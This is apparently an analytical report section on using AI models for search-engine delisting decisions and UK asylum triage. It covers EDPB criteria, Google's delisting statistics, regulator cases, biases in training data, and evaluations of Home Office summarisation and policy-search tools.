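The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, issued guidelines on delisting in 2020. Its *Search engine delisting* (2026) summarises them. A request needs one of six legal grounds, such as outdated information or an objection based on the person's situation. The search engine can refuse under one of five exceptions, most often freedom of expression and information. The table sorts the facts behind the main criteria by where a model could find them.

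| Criterion | In the request or on the page | Often elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Is the information still correct and necessary? | Publication date, events reported | A later acquittal or change of job |
| Does it date from the person's childhood? | Age, if someone mentions it | Date of birth |
| How sensitive is it? | References to health, religion or crime | Whether the person had already made it public |
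| Does the person have a role in public life? | Their role when the page appeared | Their role now |
| How much does the link harm them? | The person's own account | Evidence, such as a lost job offer |
| Does the public need it? | The subject of the page | Whether the person still does the same work |

Even the EDPB's simplest example depends on a fact that isn't on the page to be delisted. A company's website lists someone as an employee ten years after they left, and the EDPB would delist the page. A model would have to accept the request's claim that the person left or look for other evidence. If it searched the web, it might find someone else with the same name.

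When a fact is missing, the result can depend on who had to prove it. If someone objects to a link because of their situation, the search engine must delist it unless it can show compelling grounds for keeping it. But the person has to prove manifest inaccuracy. So a lack of evidence about whether the plumber still trades counts against the search engine, while a lack of evidence about whether the report is false counts against him. A regulator's code for missing facts should therefore record which side had to supply each one.

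### One request with one fact changed

The plumber objects to the link because he is losing work over it. He accepts that the report is true. He was an adult at the time and has never had a public role. The report concerns a conviction, so the search engine has to show that his customers strictly need the link today. It can point out that he still takes deposits. But the offence was minor, he repaid everyone, and he has stayed out of trouble for twenty years. The search engine should probably delist the report, although someone else deciding the case could reasonably disagree.

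Now suppose a court fined him again last year for the same thing, and nothing else changes. The 2006 report now helps show customers a pattern. That is a strong reason to keep the link, so the search engine should probably refuse the request. But the new fine isn't in the old report, and the plumber might leave it out of his letter. If he does, a model that read only those two documents would delist in both cases.

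*Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019), a study by Google staff, describes a similar omission in a request to Google from someone with two recent convictions for domestic violence. The person argued that the first conviction was spent, did not mention the second, which was not spent, and claimed that every page was about the first. Reviewers noticed this and refused the request.

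### How Google reaches a verdict

In 2019, Bertram and colleagues reported that people reviewed every request and that Google used no automation in its decisions. According to Google's *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs*, software now sorts the requests first and can decide straightforward ones. Trained reviewers, some employed by outside companies, handle the rest. Difficult cases go to senior staff and lawyers.

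Google weighs privacy against the public interest only after checking that the request contains enough information, that the person has a connection to Europe, and that the name appears on the page and brings it up in a search. Many refusals therefore involve no balancing. From 2016 to 2019, Google rejected 25.8% of links because of mistakes by requesters, such as incomplete web addresses. A model trained on those refusals would make the same kind of error as one trained on default rulings in moderation appeals.

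Google's *Right to be Forgotten Overview* lists factors Google weighs in delisting requests. Google defers strongly to a government's decision to keep a record online and gives some weight to journalists' judgment, especially about recent news. It is less likely to delist information that the requester's future clients need. It is more likely to delist sensitive data, and it leans towards delisting spent convictions. Google acknowledges that it is badly placed to judge whether a claim is true, because it can't call witnesses or take sworn evidence. The overview gives no weights for these factors.

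People whose requests fail receive a brief explanation. In October 2026 a Milan court found that Google relied too much on standardised, automated replies to comply with the GDPR (Telecompaper, *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process*). The court gave Google until 15 November to let people submit supporting documents and to explain refusals in terms they can understand (Adnkronos, *Diritto all'oblio, il Tribunale di Milano ordina a Google*, 2026). Google said it would appeal (Sky TG24, *Diritto all'oblio, Tribunale Milano accoglie azione contro Google*, 2026). Supporting documents could supply some of the outside facts a model needs.

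### Requests and delistings

Google processed requests to delist 3.2 million links between May 2014 and May 2019, and delisted 44.5% of them. By February 2025 the total had reached 6.8 million links in 1.7 million requests, and Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law* puts the delisted share at 51.3%.

Google may not have become more generous, though. The newer percentage leaves out about 900,000 links that were awaiting review or needed more information. With those included, Google again delisted 44.5% of all links requested. The five-year study also left out pending links, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable, but they show no clear change over time.

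Delisting requests are still increasing in some countries. Requests from Poland rose from about 13,800 in 2024 to nearly 24,200 in 2025, according to Polskie Radio's *Surge in Polish requests to remove search results* (2026).

The rate varies widely between kinds of content. These figures from Bertram and colleagues cover January 2016 to May 2019 and exclude misfiled requests.

| What the page contains | Links requested | Delisted |
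|---|---|---|
| No mention of the requester's name | 278,087 | 100% |
| Personal information, such as a home address | 106,996 | 96.8% |
| Sensitive information, such as health | 34,530 | 92.6% |
| Crime | 119,318 | 48.2% |
| The requester's own writing | 127,130 | 34.4% |
| Professional information | 331,693 | 20.7% |
| Professional wrongdoing | 115,438 | 19.5% |
| Political activity | 48,784 | 3.4% |
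| Other | 226,681 | 70.4% |

A program that always gave the most common outcome for a link's content category would have matched Google's decisions on 81% of these links, or 76% if pages without the requester's name are excluded. On pages about crime, it would have matched only 52%. Developers should therefore report a model's accuracy for each category, because a high overall score could mean only that the model recognises home addresses. The plumber's report would probably count as professional wrongdoing, so a model that imitated Google would start with a strong tendency to refuse his request.

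Delisting rates also vary by requester. Google delisted 77.2% of the links that minors asked it to remove, but 13.2% of those submitted by politicians and government officials. The thousand most frequent requesters, mostly law firms and reputation management companies, accounted for 16.3% of the links submitted and 23.4% of those delisted. This implies a success rate of about 64%, compared with 41% for everyone else. These requesters may choose stronger cases or write better requests. A model could learn to favour their style, so developers should split the data by requester, as they would by campaign group in moderation appeals.

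### What a regulator adds

A person whose delisting request is refused can complain to a data protection regulator. In *Delisting request made to internet search engine*, a 2022 case study from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, someone asked a search engine to remove links to criticism of their business conduct. The search engine refused because the pages concerned the person's professional life. The person called the content defamatory but had never sued the publishers, so the regulator could not say for certain whether it was.

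The regulator found that most of the disputed content was a blog post and comments, which readers would recognise as opinions rather than verified facts. The person also still worked in the same field. It concluded that people across the EU had an interest in the information and dismissed the complaint.

The decision's reasons are much more useful to a model than a bare refusal. But the outcome is hard to label because, while the complaint was open, the search engine delisted the links only in Ireland and the website took the pages down.

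Sometimes a regulator mainly gets the search engine to consider a request properly. In the Data Protection Commission's *Cross-Border Complaint*, a company rejected someone's identity documents as illegible and apparently never considered the delisting request. The linked pages showed the person's home address and phone number because the person had once run a business there. After the regulator intervened, the company reviewed the request and delisted all three links. The case is evidence about the company's procedure and its second decision, but the regulator never had to weigh the competing rights itself.

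### Why the available precedents lean towards delisting

Google has decided whether to delist about 5.9 million links, but outsiders can't use most of those decisions as precedents because Google withholds the links and its full reasons to protect requesters. Its published examples are a few sentences long. In one, it delisted a 2003 article about a Croatian family's living conditions because of the time that had passed and the lack of public interest. Without the article, a model can't learn why Google found public interest lacking.

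Reasoned rulings are scarce. The factsheet by the European Court of Human Rights and the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights covers four Court of Justice judgments on delisting by search engines and one European Court of Human Rights judgment on a publisher's failure to de-index. In its judgments, the Court of Justice answers questions of law and mostly leaves the final balancing of rights to national courts. A regulator would therefore depend heavily on its own files, which contain few complaints from those who oppose delisting.

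The public rarely knows that a search engine has removed a link, and the publisher may not know which one. The EDPB advises search engines that they generally don't need to contact the source website. Google does notify publishers where possible, but it stopped identifying the affected pages after a decision by Sweden's regulator took effect in December 2023 (Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Removed Details From Right To Be Forgotten EU Takedown Notices*). A publisher can ask Google to reconsider a removal, but it is hard to make a case without knowing which article was affected.

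Correcting decisions only after complaints can skew training data even if the original decisions were balanced. Suppose a search engine grants 500 requests and refuses 500, and gets 50 of each wrong. Twenty of the wrongly refused people complain, and the regulator corrects all 20 decisions. The record then contains 30 wrongful refusals and 50 wrongful removals. A model trained on it would learn to delist too readily, and a test on the same record would count its wrongful removals as correct.

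Training only on the regulator's rulings would not solve this. Nearly all of them came after a search engine refused to delist something, so they would include almost no examples of a search engine delisting too much.

Wrongful removals may be discovered only by luck. Bertram and colleagues describe a businessman, convicted of benefit fraud, who sent Google documents that appeared to show his acquittal. Google delisted 150 links. He later asked it to delist reports that he had also been convicted of forging court documents about the acquittal. Reviewers then checked the documents he had sent, found they were forged and restored all 150 links.

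A regulator can look for links that were wrongly removed by asking search engines for a random sample of the requests they granted. If one removal in ten were wrong, a sample of 200 would contain about 20 errors. One official could argue for keeping each link, as a publisher would, before another decides. The Strasbourg archive cases are also useful because publishers took part in them, so the judgments include arguments that are missing from most delisting files.

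### What tests of automation have shown

The evidence on automated delisting is thin. The formula by Zufall and colleagues matched a court's decision on one real request, but it produces a score instead of reasons. Google's descriptions of its automated sorting give no error rates. Bertram and colleagues analysed past decisions but did not try to predict them, and neither did the earlier research they discuss. None of this work tests whether the reasons given for a decision are the ones that produced it.

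A regulator could test the model by adding last year's fine to the plumber's file and checking whether both the decision and the reasons change. The regulator could then remove the fine but leave the model's earlier reasons in the file, to see whether the model repeats them.

Until someone has done this, a model is best suited to finding incomplete requests and listing the outside facts that an official needs. It could also recommend delisting home addresses, but with regular checks. Google kept 3.2% of links to personal information, so a model that delisted every such link would have disagreed with Google's reviewers on about 3,400 links between 2016 and 2019, and hardly anyone would have been in a position to complain. Requests about crime should go to an official, since the type of page is almost no help in deciding which side should win.

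## Use in asylum triage

The plumber's request requires weighing his privacy against the public's interest, but to decide refugee status, an official has to judge what might happen to someone who returns home. If there is a real risk of torture or inhuman treatment, Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights bars removal, and no backlog, cost or criminal record can outweigh that risk.

Some related claims do require balancing. A man with no fear of persecution might argue that removal would separate him from his children. The right to family life is not absolute, so an official uses the proportionality test to weigh it against immigration control. Past rulings could help a model with that question, as they could with delisting. But developers should keep family claims separate from persecution claims in the training data, because a model trained on family cases might let a strong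 public interest outweigh a fear of torture.

### What an official has to decide

Suppose a teacher says that police in her country beat her for organising a strike. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, she is a refugee if she has a well-founded fear of persecution because of her race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. UK officials apply this test in two steps, according to *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion by the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, which the digital rights group Open Rights Group commissioned and published in March 2026. The official first decides whether it is more likely than not that the teacher holds the political opinion she describes and fears persecution because of it. The official then decides whether there is a reasonable likelihood that she would be persecuted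 on her return, with no one to protect her.

A reasonable likelihood can be well below 50%. A 30% chance of arrest and torture could entitle the teacher to asylum, but a model that estimated her risk at 30% and went only by the most probable outcome would reject her claim.

The evidence consists mainly of the applicant's interview and information about her country, and the official must consider everything relevant. The official still has a lot to weigh, but it is evidence about risk and credibility rather than competing rights. The person who decides may not have interviewed her, so a great deal depends on the written record.

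### How triage can change the outcome

Triage determines when an official considers an asylum claim, which procedure applies, and what the official reads first. Each of these choices can affect the result, even though none of them formally decides the claim.

The order in which asylum claims are heard matters because the people who decide them change. US asylum grants have fallen so fast that an applicant could lose their case because it was heard later. In the UK, the Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has prioritised people who receive state support or housing since July 2024 to reduce hotel costs. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, a report by the chief inspector of borders, notes that this may have left fewer staff to handle other claims, such as those of unsupported applicants from countries whose nationals usually succeed.

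Routing determines how closely a claim is examined. Inspectors found that 11 of 102 case files had gone through a streamlined process, although the Home Office had told them it used no such process. Many of the 11 files contained no explanation of the decision. The Home Office replied that the reasons were elsewhere in its computer system and that it had stopped using the process for adults in August 2025. One office had used the process regularly and another never had, so the procedure an applicant went through depended partly on which office received the file.

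Time limits on interviews can also keep evidence from reaching a model. If the teacher never gets to mention that police visited her mother last month, no summary can include it. The Home Office introduced a two-hour interview in 2023, and inspectors saw files in which officials had asked applicants to keep their answers short. The Home Office says interviews can now last up to three hours. Between October 2024 and June 2025, 17.7% of completed interviews needed a further interview, compared with 2.1% in an earlier inspection, when there was no time limit.

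Governments already use software to route visa applications. The Home Office scrapped one program in 2020 after critics said it gave applicants from majority-white countries a "fast lane", according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*. A newer Home Office program sorts visitor visa applications by likely complexity.

The barristers suggest that the Home Office could use AI only to identify people with a clear right to refugee status, and they cite Canada as a precedent. Canada's immigration department has used software that can find routine visitor visa applicants eligible but can't refuse anyone. Applications it doesn't clear go to an officer. This design would suit asylum better than a program that also picks out weak claims, because a strong claim that the software missed would still get a full human decision. The applicant would wait longer, though, and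 an official who knew that the software hadn't cleared the claim might read it more sceptically. The Home Office could prevent that scepticism by hiding the software's result from the official.

### The UK pilots

The Home Office uses two AI tools in asylum cases. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses applicants' interview transcripts, which can run to more than 50 pages. Asylum Policy Search is a chat tool that finds and summarises Home Office information about conditions in different countries. Neither tool decides claims, and nothing the Home Office has published suggests that either learns from expert rulings, so they provide evidence about AI summaries but not about training a model on precedent.

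Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes the pilots, which ran between May and December 2024.

| | Case Summarisation | Policy Search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Staff using the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Staff in the comparison group | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
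| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The 23 minutes saved were 32% of the time staff spent reviewing a transcript, which implies about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. Staff saved about 12 of the 37 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. These figures are only a rough guide, because staff recorded their own cases and the Home Office chose offices that were available rather than representative.

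Specialists checked every summary before officials could use it. They excluded 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases continued without a summary. The findings on time and decision quality therefore apply only to summaries that passed this check. The Home Office has not published how many of the excluded summaries contained invented facts and how many omitted information.

Reviewers scored a sample of decisions from each group using Calibre, the Home Office's usual tool for measuring decision quality. Similar proportions met the standard, and reviewers attributed none of the failures to the summaries. But the evaluation doesn't give the number of decisions sampled, so a real difference could have gone unnoticed. For example, if the summaries reduced the share meeting the standard from 54% to 34%, a standard statistical test on 50 decisions from each group would miss the drop about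 half the time.

According to Tuckett's report, Calibre scores errors in the decision, so the barristers seem to be mistaken in believing that the Home Office merely compared how many claims succeeded in each group. Their stronger objection is that nobody measured how often the summaries omitted relevant facts.

Critics also make too much of the staff surveys. The 5% of staff who were not confident in Policy Search's accuracy were two of the 39 who replied. The 23% who were not fully confident in the interview summaries were probably six people out of 26. Surveys this small are equally weak evidence in the tools' favour.

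None of the officials interviewed thought the summaries had influenced a decision. But people don't always notice what has influenced them, and the summaries were harder to check because they contained no references to the transcript. The designers had left references out to keep the pilot simple.

Policy Search draws mainly on the Home Office's country notes, which are themselves summaries. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) therefore describes the tool's answers as "summaries of summaries". If officials are slow to update a note after a coup, the tool may accurately summarise information that is no longer true.

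### Results since the rollout

All asylum decision-makers have had access to Policy Search since July 2025. Case Summarisation became operational on 27 April 2026, according to the immigration minister at the time (Norris (2026), in *Asylum*). Both were still in use in October 2026, when Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* called for them to be suspended. Open Rights Group reports that both run on GPT-4o, a model several generations old, so their error rates are a poor guide to what current models could do. The Home Office is also developing a tool to help officials write decision letters, as Norris told Parliament in March.

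Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries from live cases. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22% failed the first review. Of the 56 that went to a second review, 30 failed again, or 15% of the 203.

Open Rights Group compares these rates with the 9% in the pilot, but the tests may have used different standards. A live summary fails if specialists find it unhelpful for getting to know the case or give it a low score for factual consistency, according to *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026). They also score whether it includes the most important facts, but a low score on that can't make it fail. A summary could therefore leave out the police visit to the teacher's mother and still pass, whereas the pilot excluded summaries with missing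 information. The live test is more lenient in that respect, so it could understate the rate of inadequate summaries.

The group also emphasises that specialists checked only 203 summaries, or about 0.3% of the total. That percentage assumes one summary for each of an estimated 70,000 cases, and the Home Office has not disclosed the actual number of summaries. The share matters less than how the Home Office chose the sample. If it chose the 203 summaries at random, the failure rate at the first review was probably between 17% and 28%, whether there were 7,000 summaries or 70,000. But 203 is too few to show whether the tool works worse for particular nationalities.

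A more important change since the pilot is that most summaries now reach officials without a specialist's check. Officials can report faulty ones to a dedicated inbox, but Illingworth found that the inbox received only seven reports in four months. If the failure rate is anywhere near 15%, officials must be missing most of the faults or not reporting them.

Some staff have also used AI without permission. Inspectors found that officials had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters, and managers said they had dealt with it. In the inspectors' mid-2025 survey, 38 of 252 decision-makers said they had used AI tools other than the two official ones for interviews or decisions.

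It is unclear whether the tools have made the asylum system faster. Open Rights Group calculates that monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. The tools did not necessarily cause this slowdown, because staffing and the mix of cases could also have changed, but the figures show that saving time on each transcript is not enough to speed up the whole system.

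### The legal dispute

The barristers accept that AI can assist with asylum decisions if there are adequate safeguards and a person makes the decision. They argue that leaving the decision to AI would breach Article 3, which requires an independent and rigorous assessment of the risk. They object to the current tools mainly because applicants don't know about them and can't correct the summaries, which they think is probably unlawful. They also warn that an official who relies on a summary instead of the transcript may overlook evidence that the law requires them to consider.

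Their opinion is not a court ruling, and they wrote it for a group that now campaigns to ban AI in immigration decisions. They also had to rely on public information. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner upheld the Home Office's refusal to release material from the pilot evaluation (ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026)).

Ministers and officials have answered some of the criticisms in Parliament, in letters and in replies to information requests. *Asylum* (Tapp, 2026), which is another minister's answer, and *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) cover two of the points below.

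| Criticism | Home Office's reply |
|---|---|
| Applicants don't know that AI summarised their interviews | Staff don't specifically tell them, because the tool is an extra aid and officials still have to read the full transcript |
| Officials may rely on the summaries | Officials must read all the evidence, and quality checks cover whether they considered it (Norris) |
| Nobody independent has audited the tools | The tools are still at an early stage (Illingworth) |
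| The tools are missing from the government's public register of algorithms | Staff are completing the entries retrospectively (Illingworth) |
| The Home Office has not published its impact assessments | It had not decided in April 2026 whether to publish the data protection assessments (Tapp), and has since released redacted versions |
| The Home Office did not follow the government's own AI guidance | It confirmed this, with reference to the pilots (Alsherif and Deen) |

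Critics say the claim that the tool saves 23 minutes contradicts the claim that officials still read everything. Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that officials read the summary instead of the transcript. This is too strong, because an official who returns to a case weeks after the interview might read the transcript faster with a summary as a reminder. The Home Office could settle the question by recording how long officials keep the transcript open with and without a summary.

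The barristers suggest a better design: the tool would index the transcript instead of summarising it. For the teacher, it might list the paragraphs about the beating, the strike and the visit to her mother. The official would then read her own words, and mistakes would be easier to find. An index can also leave things out, so the official would still need to read the rest.

### Predicting who gets asylum

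Researchers have gone further than the Home Office and trained programs to predict asylum decisions. *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (Raman, Vera and Manna, 2022) reports that earlier programs predicted US immigration court decisions with 80% to 87% accuracy. Programs limited to information available before the hearing reached 71% to 81%. Some of this research examined the influence of legally irrelevant facts, such as the weather and the previous day's football results.

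A program can reach this level of accuracy without any information about an applicant's claim. *Refugee Roulette* describes two Miami judges who granted asylum to 5% and 88% of their Colombian applicants. If the two had decided equal numbers of cases, a program given only the judge's name could have refused everyone before the first judge and granted everyone before the second. It would have been right 91.5% of the time only by reproducing the judges' habits, compared with 53.5% for the majority baseline of refusing everyone.

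Zambrano describes an asylum study that found this pattern. Its programs were highly accurate, but largely because they knew the judge, the date and the court. They became more accurate when the researchers kept only judges with very high or very low grant rates. That fits the idea that the programs had learned judges' habits, although one-sided judges are easy for any program to predict, as in the French custody study.

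Raman and colleagues examined nearly six million US immigration proceedings. They attribute 58.54% of the variation in asylum decisions to the political climate and differences between judges, and conclude that these factors matter more than the merits of the case. But they had no data on the merits. They treated cases as similar if the applicants had the same nationality and the decisions came from the same court and five-year period, so a case with medical evidence of torture could count as similar to one without it. Their results are good evidence that decisions vary with time and place, but can't show how much the merits count.

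Removing the judge's name from the training data would not fully solve the problem, because the court, the date and the way the facts are written can help identify the judge. Developers should swap those details too, as in the test with Marek Nowak's name.

Language models can have similar problems without any training on asylum rulings. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between invented immigrants in 10,000 pairs. The models always gave a usable answer, and most of the applicants' features had a statistically significant effect on the models' choices. These effects show only that the choices followed a pattern, since a model that always preferred one nationality would also produce them. *Digital Gatekeepers* interprets them as a sign that the models decide thoughtfully rather than randomly. The choices were also unrelated to fear of persecution.

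Models are much more reliable when they only have to extract the result from a written decision. In *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (2026), a study of Canadian refugee rulings, two language models disagreed on the outcome of only one of 555 decisions. But for 172 of the same decisions, it remained unclear whether the person had claimed asylum late. Developers could therefore easily collect thousands of outcomes and still lack facts needed to explain them.

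### Wrongful refusals that stay in the record

Even with complete facts, asylum outcomes would be doubtful training data. Inspectors calculated that 54% of the UK asylum decisions sampled in the year to October 2025 met the Home Office's quality standard. Another 40% had serious errors but probably the right outcome, and the remaining 6% probably had the wrong outcome or a serious failing in an area such as safeguarding. A separate check of 47 grants of asylum found that 37 lacked enough evidence and were likely to be wrong, so mistakes include wrongful grants as well as wrongful refusals.

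Many of the people who made these decisions were not experts. The Home Office recruited more than 800 decision-makers in 2023 without testing them for the skills the job requires, and those who left had typically stayed about 11 months. A model trained on their decisions would have many precedents but little expertise to learn from.

Appeals correct some wrongful refusals, but the offices that made those refusals don't always find out. After the Home Office changed its casework system, it could no longer send these offices data on appeal outcomes, a problem it expected to fix by the end of 2025. Developers who took only the original decisions from such a system would train their model on refusals that judges had already overturned.

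Some wrongful refusals never reach a judge. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 100 people, of whom 70 appeal and 50 win. The other 50 refusals stay in the record as if they were correct. If a better model granted asylum to all 100, a test based on that record would count half of its correct answers as mistakes.

Removal makes those errors especially hard to discover. If police arrest the teacher when she lands, she probably can't tell the Home Office, and no routine process adds the arrest to her file. Her file then looks the same as that of someone who was refused and returned safely. If developers treat both refusals as correct, the model learns to refuse people like her.

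The Home Office could obtain some of the missing evidence before it removes anyone. It could randomly sample 300 unappealed refusals and give each file, without the original decision, to a panel of experienced asylum judges. If the panels would have granted asylum in 15 cases, the rate of probable wrongful refusals would be 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 8%. The Home Office could then reopen those 15 claims, and the panels' decisions would be much better training data than the originals. Panels can't recover evidence that the interview missed, so some people should also have a new interview.

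These samples would still be far too small to justify letting a model refuse claims. Suppose the Home Office considered one wrongful refusal as bad as the cost of 10,000 human reviews. By the earlier formula, the model would need more than 99.99% confidence before refusing a claim, and confirming that accuracy would take about 30,000 test refusals without a mistake. A model could more safely index transcripts, point out missing documents and suggest clear grants for quick approval, with an official deciding all remaining claims.
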